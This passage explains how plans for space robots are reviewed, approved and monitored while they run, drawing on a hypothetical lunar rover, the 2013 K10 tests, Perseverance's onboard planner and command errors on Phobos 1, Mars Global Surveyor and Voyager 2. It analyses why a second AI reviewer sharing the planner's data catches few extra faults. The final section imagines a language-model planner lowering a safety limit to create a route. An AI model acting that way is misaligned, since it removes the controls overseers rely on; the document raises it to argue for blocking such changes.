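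After making a correction, the engineers have to test again with data they did not use to make it. They need a simulation or a physical test that responds to what the new software does. Replaying a recording of an old drive is not enough, because if the old software steered left of a rock and the new software steers right, the recording cannot show what would have happened on the right.

Long ground tests can still reveal problems that short ones miss. NASA (2026) describes a test in which a compact four-wheeled prototype drove about 26 kilometres in the Colorado Desert of southern California. A drive that long exposes the rover to far more variety than a sandbox does, though the sand is still under Earth gravity.

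The last stage also needs small steps. Wang and colleagues warn that approaching a satellite correctly in a ground test does not show that a robot can hold on to it in space. They suggest testing representative stages of a task one after another in flight. JPL introduced Perseverance's onboard scheduling software in a similar way, testing it mostly in simulation before giving it increasingly realistic and complex work on Mars. On its first delivery, the lunar rover could carry an empty box a short way over firm ground, with the cable well out of reach.

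## People who review and approve the plan

After the last simulation, someone must decide whether to send the plan to the robot. For the errand with the sample box, the astronaut can decide alone in a few seconds. On larger missions, several people divide the work, and they need different information and powers.

### Five jobs

| Job | What the person needs to know | Time it takes | Authority | Effect of a long signal delay |
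|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | What the mission needs and what the robot can do | Minutes to days | To decide how the mission uses the robot | Almost none |
| Answering questions | The fact that the robot lacks | Seconds | To settle that one point | The robot waits for a round trip after each question |
| Reviewing | The plan, its likely results and the data behind it | Minutes to hours | To send the plan back for changes | Almost none if the review comes before the uplink |
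| Approving | What the reviewers found and which risks remain | Minutes | To accept those risks or refuse | Almost none for a plan sent in advance, but a round trip for a choice that comes up on the way |
| Interrupting | What the robot is doing now | Seconds | To stop the robot without asking anyone | The order arrives too late |

A reviewer looks for errors in the plan, while the approver accepts the remaining risk on the mission's behalf. One person can do both jobs. The approver needs a realistic way to say no. If refusing would waste a day of a rover's time and nobody has prepared a simpler plan, the approver will be under pressure to agree.

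Delay hinders interrupting more than any other job. Suppose the rover is driving towards the power cable at 0.1 metres per second and its operator takes 2 seconds to react to the video. Without a delay, the rover travels 20 centimetres before it stops. With a round-trip delay of 8 seconds it travels a metre, and with the 25 minutes typical of Mars, about 150 metres. People on Earth can still cancel later parts of a Mars rover's sequence, but they cannot react in time to stop a wheel from catching on something.

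Even a short delay makes it harder to follow what a robot is doing. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (Burns, Mellinkoff and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment at the University of Colorado in which people steered a small rover by joystick to find painted rocks. The search took significantly longer with a 2.6-second delay than with a 0.3-second one. The paper gives the increase as 150 per cent in its text but 50 per cent in a caption, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Searches also took longer when the video ran at 4 frames per second instead of 5.

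### Three astronauts and a rover in California

In the summer of 2013, NASA tested how one astronaut in space could supervise a rover with limited help from the ground. The tests imitated a future mission in which a crew near the Moon uses a rover to set up a radio telescope on the far side (Fong, Bualat and colleagues, 2014, *Testing Astronaut-Controlled Telerobotic Operation of Rovers from the International Space Station*). The rover, K10, drove around an outdoor test area in California and unrolled strips of plastic film in place of antennas.

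A team on the ground wrote the plans. The astronaut chose one, sent it to K10 and watched the rover carry it out on a three-dimensional map, with a round-trip delay of 0.5 to 0.75 seconds. If something went wrong, the astronaut could take over by sending single commands. Ground control remained responsible for the overall plan and for serious problems. None of the three astronauts had used the system before, and each had an hour of training followed by about two hours with the rover.

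| Date | Astronaut | Work | Plans completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Chris Cassidy | Survey the site | 6 of 6 |
| 17 June | Chris Cassidy | Lay the film | 5 or 6 of 7 |
| 26 July | Luca Parmitano | Lay the film | 7 of 7 |
| 26 July | Luca Parmitano | Photograph the film | 6 of 9 |
| 20 August | Karen Nyberg | Lay the rest of the film | 4 of 4 |
| 20 August | Karen Nyberg | Photograph the film | 9 of 9 |

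The entry is uncertain because two reports give different numbers of completed plans. *Surface Telerobotics*, by Bualat, Fong and colleagues, lists five because a data connection on the rover failed partway through the sixth, while the later paper lists six.

The astronauts spent 23 to 34 per cent of each phase supervising the rover while it worked on its own, and at most 24 per cent driving it manually. Lost radio contact, preparation and questionnaires took up much of the rest. The astronauts rated their workload between 1 and 3 on a ten-point scale, where 3 means they had enough spare capacity for any additional task they wanted to do. Fong and colleagues therefore suggest that an astronaut might be able to do other work while supervising.

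The team also measured situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on. At random moments, the astronauts turned to a second laptop and answered questions about what the rover was doing (perception), what that meant (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection). Approving a plan depends mostly on projection. Each astronaut had all three kinds more than 67 per cent of the time. Fong and colleagues call this a high level, but an astronaut could still have lacked at least one kind almost a third of the time.

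Awareness fell from the first session to the third as the tasks became harder. The workload ratings did not rise, and Nyberg's ratings in the third session were the lowest. Each session had a different person, so individual differences could explain this. Still, the result is a reason not to treat operators' reports of feeling in control as a measure of what they know. It also weakens the case for giving a supervisor other work, although the tests did not try that.

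### The picture that nobody retook

The team had planted problems for the astronauts to find: obstacles that trapped the rover, poor pictures, and a low battery that they had to discuss with people on the ground. Fong and colleagues report that all the astronauts' interventions succeeded.

That result covers only the problems on which an astronaut acted. In the first session, K10 took five panoramas, two of them in the wrong direction. Bualat and colleagues report that Cassidy retook one, but they do not explain whether he overlooked the other or judged it good enough. If he overlooked it, one miss in two chances is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. The tests show that a newly trained astronaut can supervise a rover and rescue it from a trap, but not how reliably an astronaut notices an error that is easy to miss.

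Mission planners could measure how often a reviewer misses faults by planting some in the plans. A reviewer who misses 2 out of 20 has a measured miss rate of 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. Planners who want to rely on a reviewer would need to plant many more faults and mix them in with ordinary work, so that the reviewer doesn't know when to expect them.

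Before laying any film, Parmitano had K10 drive each route with the film dispenser switched off, a precaution that deserves wider use. This tested the routes on the actual ground, whereas a simulation can only test them against a map. A rehearsal takes extra time and works only if the practice run is harmless. The lunar rover could drive to the lander with an empty gripper before it carried the samples, although this would use a lot of its battery.

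### How review fails

The simplest reason reviewers skim a plan is that there is too much to read. Perseverance's robotics group can produce thousands of commands a day. Reading 1,000 of them at 10 seconds each would take about 2 hours and 47 minutes, not counting time to think about how they interact, so a reviewer with an hour could not read them all carefully.

Software meant to help can add to a supervisor's workload. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, an assistant that a JPL-led team built for an underground robot contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The rules let only one person supervise all the robots. The first version reminded the supervisor of each task, but the supervisor still had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm the outcome. Preparing and deploying four robots involved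 about 60 tasks, or one every 30 seconds if they all had to fit into the contest's 30-minute setup period.

Reviewers can start approving plans out of habit, which is harder to notice than overload. If one plan in 200 contains a serious error and a reviewer sees 20 plans a day, the reviewer will see a bad plan about once every ten working days. After a few months of approving almost every plan, the reviewer may start to approve plans before reading them.

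People also come to trust a system that is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias when it leads people to overlook errors or follow bad advice. Some of this trust is reasonable. Suppose the same reviewer catches 90 per cent of the bad plans but also objects to 5 per cent of the good ones. If 5 out of 1,000 plans are bad, the reviewer raises about 4.5 correct objections and 50 mistaken ones, so about eleven out of twelve objections are wrong. The reviewer learns from experience that the planner is usually right when they disagree, and colleagues lose patience with the delays.

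An objection is still valuable, because a plan to which this reviewer objects has about an 8 per cent chance of being bad, compared with 0.5 per cent for a plan picked at random. If the plan could wreck the rover, that is more than enough reason to stop and look. A team that judges its reviewers by how often their objections are right will discourage objections it needs.

The display can defeat even a careful reviewer if it shows the plan without its consequences. For the rover's errand, a list of commands might include "GRIP BOX_3" and five pairs of coordinates. The astronaut would have to work out what these mean for the samples, the battery and the cable. A more useful screen would show:

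- the rover delivers box 3, which the inventory lists as empty
- the rover passes 2.1 metres from the cable, and the limit is 2 metres
- the charge at the end is 20 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent

A motion preview would also show the arm's path, but not what is in the box. If the inventory is out of date, the first line on the screen will be false, and reviewers might find it more convincing than a list of coordinates because it is in plain English.

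### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second person checking each plan can catch errors that the first reviewer misses. If each reviewer misses an error with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability p². When p is 0.1, the chance of missing the error falls from 10% with one reviewer to 1% with two.

Reviewers' mistakes are usually related, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. The correlation ρ measures this on a scale where 0 means that one reviewer's miss reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same errors. The probability that both miss is then

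p² + ρp(1 − p)

To see why, write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The variance of this number is p(1 − p). Multiplying the variance by ρ gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the chance of a shared miss exceeds p². For p = 0.1:

| ρ | Chance that both miss | Faulty plans that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.0325 | About 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 55 |
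| 0.9 | 0.091 | 91 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |

A single reviewer would let 100 errors through. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer would, on average, catch 45 of those errors and miss the other 55.

Adding a second reviewer may also make the first one less careful. If each assumes the other will catch any mistake, the chance p that each misses one might rise from 0.1 to 0.25. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss it would be about 0.16, which is higher than the 0.1 for one careful person working alone.

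An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or bored, and it can read 1,000 commands in the time a person takes to read a few. But it often receives the same map, inventory and description of the task as the AI model that wrote the plan. Suppose 5 per cent of all faulty plans look correct in that shared data, so that any reviewer who relies on it will miss them. Suppose also that each reviewer misses about 5.3 per cent of the other faulty plans, independently. Each then has an overall miss rate of 10 per cent, and the two together miss

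0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. A third reviewer with the same data would reduce the figure only to about 0.050, and a hundred more would not lower it below 0.05. If both reviewers are copies of one model, they will probably also share blind spots in their reasoning, which raises the correlation further.

A weaker reviewer with separate evidence can be more useful than a stronger one who tends to miss the same errors as the AI reviewer. Suppose the AI misses 10 per cent of errors, a person misses 30 per cent, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 per cent. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 5.5 per cent. The drivers who changed Claude's route on Mars had separate evidence, because they could see ground-level pictures that Claude had not received.

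For the rover, a second AI model could check whether the plan matches the astronaut's words, keeps its distance from the mapped cable and leaves enough charge. If the inventory wrongly lists the samples in box 3, the planner will choose the wrong box and the second model will approve it. A camera picture of the open box would help more than another model.

### Authentic commands that did harm

Three space probes show what can happen when authorized operators send a wrong command. The probes had no arms or wheels, but their operators also had to command a distant machine in advance.

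The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 towards Mars in July 1988. On 29 August, controllers sent it a software update with a one-character error. According to The Space Review, the update switched off the system that kept the spacecraft pointed correctly, something engineers would do only during tests on the ground. The solar panels turned away from the Sun and the batteries ran down. Nobody noticed until the spacecraft missed a scheduled contact on 2 September.

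Accounts of the failure differ. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Roald Sagdeev, the head of the institute responsible, blamed the accidental omission of a character. NASA's *Phobos 1* attributes the failure to a faulty command sequence and dates the shutdown to 2 September, four days after the update. The onboard software also lacked a safeguard that could have blocked a command to switch off the pointing system in flight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Solar Study Plan Hindered as Soviet Spacecraft Phobos 1 Loses Contact*, some American experts expected the probe's computers to correct the problem automatically, but the computers did not, and controllers never regained contact.

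Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, had worked for ten years when it went silent in November 2006. A NASA review board traced the loss to a correction that had itself gone wrong, as NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) explains:

1. In September 2005, the team updated the emergency pointing angle of the main antenna on two redundant control systems. They entered the angle with slightly different precision each time, which had no practical effect but left the two memories inconsistent.
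2. A later readout of the memory revealed the difference. In June 2006, the team sent a correction to the wrong memory address. It disabled the limits on how far a solar panel could turn and corrupted the emergency antenna angle.
3. On 2 November, an ordinary command to move the solar panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The spacecraft concluded that the panel was stuck and went into an emergency orientation.
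4. That orientation exposed a battery to the Sun. The software mistook the overheating for overcharging and stopped charging the battery.
5. The other battery could not supply the spacecraft alone. Both were probably empty within 12 hours.

The team could have repaired the memory at any time in the five months between the second and third steps if anyone had known about the error. After the third step, they had almost no chance. The corrupted angle pointed the antenna away from Earth, so controllers could not see that the batteries were failing. Other receivers recorded a faint signal a few hours after the fault, but the team did not discover this until the following week.

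The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. A second reviewer following the same procedures might therefore have approved the correction too. If the team had read the whole memory again after the correction and compared it with what they had meant to write, they would probably have found the two damaged values. That check uses data from the spacecraft, so it would not repeat a mistake in the team's list of addresses. The board found no direct evidence that the mission's budget and staff cuts over the years had caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk.

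In July 2023, when Voyager 2 was almost 20 billion kilometres away, its controllers prepared a small adjustment to keep its antenna pointed at Earth. In Cosmos' *How did NASA lose and recover Voyager 2?*, project manager Suzanne Dodd explains that the team found a wrong value when reviewing the command and built a corrected version. Then somebody accidentally sent the old one. The antenna turned 2 degrees away from Earth, which cut off contact in both directions.

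NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) gives the outcome but not the mix-up, so the explanation comes from an interview Dodd gave while an investigation was still under way. NASA's antenna in Australia sent an unusually strong signal telling Voyager 2 to point its antenna back at Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the controllers waited another 18.5 hours for the response. Contact resumed on 4 August. If the signal had failed, the spacecraft would have corrected its own orientation on 15 October, because its designers had programmed it to do so several times a year.

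Software can prevent this kind of mix-up by tying each approval to an exact file. When a reviewer approves a command file, a program calculates a fingerprint, a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes. The transmission software recalculates the fingerprint just before the uplink and blocks any file without a matching approval. This would have stopped Voyager 2's old file, as long as nobody had approved it before finding the mistake. It would also catch a character lost between review and transmission. It would not have saved Mars Global Surveyor, because the team had chosen the wrong addresses before anyone could approve the file.

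Estimating how often operators send wrong commands requires a count of every command and every error, including the harmless ones, so a list of three accidents is not enough. Even a very low error rate matters when a team sends many commands. A team that sends 1,000 commands a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong will send a wrong command about every 100 days.

### Approving everything or delegating routine decisions

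If a person must approve every action, they can notice a danger that no flight rule mentions, and it is clear afterwards who made the decision. For a mission that sends one plan a day, approval also takes little time compared with writing the plan.

Getting human approval first is impractical for decisions that come up while the robot is working. If a Mars rover needed permission to go around each of 20 rocks, it would spend more than eight hours waiting for signals. Perseverance already makes such choices itself. Fong and colleagues attribute much of the safety of the 2013 tests to K10's ability to avoid obstacles.

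Reviewers who must approve every decision also have less time for the dangerous ones. Suppose a reviewer has one hour for 205 decisions, five of which could damage the rover. Dividing the hour equally leaves less than 18 seconds for each. If the rover makes the 200 harmless decisions itself, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each of the other five.

Kaufmann and colleagues made a similar change to Copilot. The second version performs most routine tasks without prompting the supervisor, checks the results and retries tasks that fail. It reports repeated failures to the supervisor. A person must still decide whether a robot enters a cave, where the team might lose it, but the robot deploys itself once a person approves.

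The review now depends on choosing the right five decisions. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) describes the correction that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor as a routine memory load. Voyager 2's command was a small adjustment of a kind the team had planned. A team that delegated whatever seemed routine would have delegated both. A better test is what the command could do if any value in it were wrong. Writing directly to memory could change almost anything on Mars Global Surveyor, so it needed a thorough check however often the team did it.

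For the lunar rover, this might produce the following division:

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which side of a rock to pass | The rover | A mistake costs a few seconds, and the limits on distance still apply |
| Starting the errand | The astronaut, once for the whole plan | The rover could take the wrong box or run low on charge |
| Crossing the power cable | The astronaut, separately | Damage to the cable could affect the lander |
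| Changing the stored position of the cable | The control centre, after a crew member confirms the position by sight | Every later plan depends on it |

The astronaut's approval of the errand covers only the plan shown on the display. The rover must request approval again and wait for an answer before it changes the box or takes a different route past the cable.

Before approving a plan to deliver box 3, the astronaut can also open the box and check what is inside, which neither the planner nor an AI reviewer can do.

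## Checks on the robot while it acts

A plan that passed every earlier check can still fail while the rover carries it out. After the astronaut has opened box 1, seen the samples and approved the plan, a colleague might move part of the power cable to reach a connector, or the gripper might lose its hold on the box's handle. The battery might also be colder than the planning model assumed, with its charge at 70 per cent instead of 75.

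The robot has to carry out the last checks itself because people far away cannot catch such changes in time. If a signal takes 40 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth and back, a rover moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 240 metres after an event before a command to stop arrives.

### Before an action starts

Wang and colleagues describe software that checks a command's coordinate frame, units and limits, and the age of the observations it is based on. The frame matters because "Drive 2 metres along x" could send a rover towards a lander in one frame and towards a cable in another.

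The command also needs an expiry time, because its sequence number does not show when it was sent. If a spoken command is valid for 60 seconds, the rover refuses it after that. This works only if the rover's clock agrees with the clock used to set the expiry time. A rover whose clock is 90 seconds slow could still obey the command 150 seconds after the astronaut gave it.

Next, the rover uses its sensors to test the action's preconditions again. In the planning model, the gripper holds the box after "pick up". A force sensor in the wrist can confirm that the real gripper does too. A 6-kilogram box weighs about 10 newtons on the Moon, so if the reading has not changed, the box is still on the ground.

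The same sensor could reveal that the rover has picked up the wrong box. An empty box with a mass of 2 kilograms would weigh only about 3 newtons, and if somebody had recorded the expected weight, the rover could refuse to deliver it. But this requires a sensitive instrument, and the force sensor on Perseverance's arm only has to be accurate to within 65 newtons, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

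The rover should also check its charge before it moves. The errand needs 75 per cent and the rover has 70, so it has to charge for longer first.

### How Perseverance reschedules its day

Perseverance adjusts to delays, failures and unexpected temperatures with software called the On Board Planner, which took control of its schedule on 5 October 2023. Before that, a master sequence fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities under-ran their allowances by 28 per cent on average. With the On Board Planner, people on Earth set conditions and the rover works out the times:

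| | Set on Earth | Decided on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Which to attempt, their priorities and which are optional | Which ones still fit |
| Time | The period in which each activity may run | The exact start |
| Order | Which activities must finish or succeed before others start | The order of the rest |
| Battery | The lowest permitted charge, and the charge to leave for the next plan | When to sleep and wake |
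| Heating | Which motors and instruments need it | When it starts and how long it lasts |

The planner must also stay within peak power limits, keep to scheduled radio contacts and avoid running two activities at once if they need the same equipment. It cannot create new scientific activities.

The first of two programs takes the activities in order of priority and finds each one a time that satisfies the constraints. It never moves an activity it has already placed, so it may miss the best schedule, but it leaves more of the rover's slow processor free for other software. The developers also proved that the calculation always ends (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

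The second program compares the schedule with what is happening. It can start an activity early if the previous one has finished and there is enough energy, or extend the heating if a motor is colder than expected. If an activity has waited too long, the second program vetoes it and the first program tries to reschedule it. The first program also revises the schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and after any failure or large change in timing.

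Operators have to decide what should happen after a failure. In one test, engineers made activity A fail. Activity C required A to succeed, so it dropped out of the schedule. Activities D and E still ran, because each required only that the activity before it had finished or dropped out.

The lunar rover should start "drive to the lander" only after "pick up the box" succeeds. If the pick-up only had to finish, the rover could drive to the lander with an empty gripper after a failed attempt. "Return to the astronaut" should require only that the delivery finish, because otherwise a failed delivery could leave the rover waiting forever.

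### Testing the planner and measuring its benefit

Every delay or failure can lead to a different schedule, and JPL's engineers could not test every possible schedule. They wrote tests for 154 requirements and ran adapted versions of plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars. They found and resolved 57 anomalies, including several critical ones in heating control. They resolved some by changing the software and others with workarounds, such as a new flight rule.

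The team then tested the planner on a nearly identical rover on Earth and in three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff completed training before the planner took over.

By 25 September 2025, it had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days and recalculated the schedule 10,688 times, or about 16 times a day. Chien reports very few anomalies, and none that forced the team to return to the old method. If each plan is treated as an independent trial, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such failures is about 3/384, or 0.8 per cent per plan. This is good evidence that the whole arrangement, including the people who write the plans, is reliable, but it does not cover smaller scheduling mistakes.

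*First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that the planner has raised Perseverance's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent. This figure relies on an estimate of what the rover would have done under the old method, because nobody can repeat the same day on Mars. An informal analysis by Chien covers part of the gain. Over more than 300 Martian days, the rover completed 96 per cent of its optional activities, which added about 7.7 per cent to its other work. Saved energy also means the rover spends fewer days recharging, but a count of optional activities does not include this benefit.

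Another test may take place on the Moon. According to *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026), NASA plans to send three small rovers there in late 2026 that will revise their shared plans when one runs low on charge.

### Avoiding hazards during a drive

The On Board Planner decides when a drive starts, while a separate program, AutoNav, steers the rover around obstacles. AutoNav maps the ground with pairs of camera images and avoids the hazards it detects and any areas that planners on Earth have marked as keep-out zones. If a detour makes the drive longer, the On Board Planner can delay the next activity.

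Planners can also choose a guarded mode, in which the rover stops at an obstacle, or have it follow their path without reacting to obstacles. By December 2025, Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres, about 75 per cent of it in the obstacle-avoiding mode and 23 per cent on paths sent directly from Earth.

A keep-out zone needs a margin, because the rover's position is uncertain and it cannot stop instantly. Wang and colleagues list the errors and delays that a spacecraft's clearance has to cover. Applied to the rover, the list gives the distance from the cable at which it must start to brake:

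limit + position error + steering error + v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed towards the cable, t is the time the rover needs to sense and react, and a is its deceleration. Suppose the limit is 2 metres, the position error 0.3 metres, the steering error 0.1 metres and the reaction time 2 seconds. At 0.1 metres per second, with a deceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, the distance is

2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 2.65 m

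When the rover drives parallel to the cable, the last two terms disappear, but the rover still has to stay 2.4 metres away. A route that passes at 2.1 metres would meet the flight rule but trigger a stop during the drive on the Moon. The planner and the rover therefore have to use the same margins.

The error in the rover's estimated position grows as it drives, so a zone that is correct on the map can end up in the wrong place relative to the wheels. Perseverance can now correct its estimated position by comparing pictures of its surroundings with a map made from orbit. The computer that does this has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. When the rover first used the complete method in February 2026, one attempt failed and the next two gave identical results.

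### Runtime monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor is software on the robot that tracks execution and stops or changes it when the robot is about to exceed a limit. Perseverance monitors wheel slip, tilt, motor current and the forces on its arm, among other things. It measures slip with visual odometry, which estimates the rover's movement from successive camera images.

If stopping is not enough, a backup controller can take over the steering. It is a cautious program whose behaviour engineers have verified in advance. Before each short step, the software calculates all the states the robot could reach during that step, allowing for disturbances. The main controller continues only if the backup could bring the robot to safety from all of them. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

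According to Wang and colleagues, Abate and colleagues tested this method by using it to keep a spacecraft within a line-of-sight limit. The software overestimated the set of reachable states so that an error would be more likely to cause an unnecessary takeover than a late one. Wang and colleagues call the result "ground intervention", which apparently refers to ASTROS, the test platform on Earth, and not to a command from mission control.

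The guarantee depends on the engineers' assumptions about the spacecraft's dynamics, its actuators and the largest possible disturbance. A backup controller for the lunar rover would need similar assumptions about the ground. If loose soil reduced the rover's deceleration from 0.1 to 0.01 metres per second squared, its braking distance at 0.1 metres per second would grow from 5 to 50 centimetres. A controller designed for firm ground would start braking 45 centimetres too late.

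### A learned planner on the space station

Engineers can also have one program propose a movement and another enforce the limits. Stanford researchers tested this on the free-flying robot Astrobee. *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) explains that Astrobee's planning software breaks a difficult route problem into a series of simpler ones, which can take a long time to solve from scratch on a small computer.

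The researchers trained a model on thousands of earlier solutions to suggest a first path, which an optimiser then adjusts to meet the safety constraints. A bad suggestion can slow the optimiser or make it fail, but it does not relax the constraints.

Astrobee flew each of 18 routes twice, once with the usual starting path and once with the learned one. The learned starting path made planning 50 to 60 per cent faster, especially in cluttered areas, tight corridors and manoeuvres involving rotation. That would help a robot that has just detected a change and needs a new path quickly.

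The researchers used virtual obstacles to avoid collisions, so the experiment tested planning around known obstacles, not Astrobee's ability to detect a bag floating in its way. Operators could also abort a run. *The ReSWARM Microgravity Flight Experiments* (2023) points out that Astrobee can have difficulty even finding its own position, because it compares camera images with a stored map and the station's interior keeps changing.

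### Where the robot can wait

After a monitor or a backup controller intervenes, the robot needs a safe state, a condition in which it can wait for instructions without harm. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) gives two examples from Astrobee. The robot stops when it detects an obstacle, and it holds its position and keeps recording video when it loses contact with the ground.

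A spacecraft near another one cannot simply stop, because both are moving in orbit. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023), the backup controller steers the inspecting spacecraft onto an elliptical path around its target, where it can stay with little or no thrust.

Stopping can be dangerous for a rover as well. It could slide on a slope, or use up its battery keeping itself warm in the shade. The best response depends on where it is:

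| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| On firm, level ground | Stop and keep hold of the box |
| Starting to slip on a slope | Back down to the last level spot |
| In shade with a low battery | Drive to the nearest known sunlit spot, if the charge allows |
| A cable caught around a wheel | Stop the motors and wait for a person |

The second and third responses involve more driving, so the rover has to check that the way is clear. If an astronaut orders it to stop, it should obey first, because the astronaut may have seen someone behind the rover.

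The rover then reports to the operator. The report should include the check that failed, the measured value and the limit, as well as the rover's position, its charge and whether it still holds the box. The operator needs these facts, not just a message such as "Drive failed", to write a new plan. Resending the old plan would repeat actions the rover has already completed.

### When the cable has moved

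Suppose the colleague's change has left the power cable lying across the approved route, while the map still shows it in its old position. The rover's checks could go like this:

| Check | What the rover finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format and expiry | The command is complete and 20 seconds old | Pass |
| Preconditions | The charge is sufficient and the mapped cable is clear of the route | Pass |
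| Keep-out zone | The route avoids the zone around the old position | Pass |
| Obstacle detection | The cable is thin and lies almost flat | Possibly missed |
| Motor monitor | The current rises as the cable tightens around a wheel | Stop, after contact |

The first three checks pass because they rely on the approved plan or the old map. The keep-out zone now covers empty ground. AutoNav-style software may also miss the cable, because it detects shapes that could block or tilt the rover, and a cable two centimetres thick barely changes the shape of the ground.

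As a further precondition, the rover could photograph the cable's mapped position before setting off and confirm that the cable is still there. Checking a known position is easier than searching the whole route for a thin cable. If the picture shows bare ground, the rover would stay where it is and report that the map is out of date. It would need to photograph the full length of the cable near the route, because somebody might have moved only one stretch.

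The rover could find the cable in its pictures and add a temporary keep-out zone around it. The rover should also keep the old zone until a crew member confirms the change. It can then propose a new route for the astronaut to approve.

A backup controller alone would not solve the problem, because if the software did not detect the cable, it would classify the route as safe and let the main controller continue.

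### False alarms

A monitor that reacts to every unusual reading will stop the robot too often. Suppose a rover's motor sensor takes 64 readings a second and noise pushes 1 in 1,000 of them over the limit. A monitor that responded to a single high reading would stop the rover about every 16 seconds. If it waited for three high readings in a row, and the errors were independent, a false alarm would occur about once in a billion readings, or every six months of continuous driving. The wait would add only about 0.03 seconds. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent than this because one fault can affect several readings in a row.

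Some alarms on Perseverance lasted for several readings. Engineers had changed the motor settings to prevent sudden braking, but as a side effect, the software stopped tracking the motors' movement too soon after releasing them. This led to high current readings and further stops. The engineers solved this by having the software track the motors for longer.

Limits can also be too strict. In December 2021, Perseverance's arm stopped during a normal movement because a sideways force exceeded its limit by 1 newton. The team raised the limit, but similar stops occurred twice in 2024. Maimone and colleagues call such stops "nuisance faults". The team then calculated special limits for the arm's storage position that still kept every part within its structural strength.

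AutoNav's original tilt limit of 16 degrees worked well on the crater floor, but in 2024 steep slopes and dense rocks prevented all AutoNav driving for two months. The team raised the limit after simulations showed that doing so would not harm overall performance. Waiting for repeated alarms before changing a limit loses driving time, but changing it without such simulations could remove a necessary warning.

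### Who may override a monitor

Late in 2024, Perseverance crossed a 75-metre stretch of ground with so few visible features that visual odometry failed 34 times, stopping two drives. Visual odometry normally works 99.83 per cent of the time, and these failures made up 42 per cent of all those on the mission up to December 2025.

For the next drive, on 3 December, planners replaced the usual response to these failures with a looser rule that visual odometry had to succeed at least once every 20 metres. According to the design specifications, the rover could still free itself after spinning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The ground had also proved firm on the previous drives. The failures continued for 26 metres, and then visual odometry worked normally again.

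The override was careful because the planners knew why the alarm was occurring, had time to consider the danger and kept a limit in case they were wrong. The limit was important because a surface that seems firm can hide loose sand, as Spirit's planners found.

The lunar mission could give people different powers according to what they can see and how much time they have:

| Limit | Who may override it | Condition |
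|---|---|---|
| Distance from the cable | The astronaut | For one crossing, after looking at the cable |
| Wheel slip | The control centre | For one drive, with a higher limit in its place |
| Minimum charge | The control centre | Only if the rover can still reach a place to recharge |
| Maximum tilt | Nobody during the errand | A change needs new analysis and tests |
| An order to stop | The sender, or the astronaut beside the rover | After checking that the way is clear |

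The planning software should not be able to change any of these limits. Otherwise, a language model that could not find a permitted route might reduce the minimum distance from the cable to create one. An override should expire when the action it covers ends, so that the rover needs new permission to drive back over the cable.
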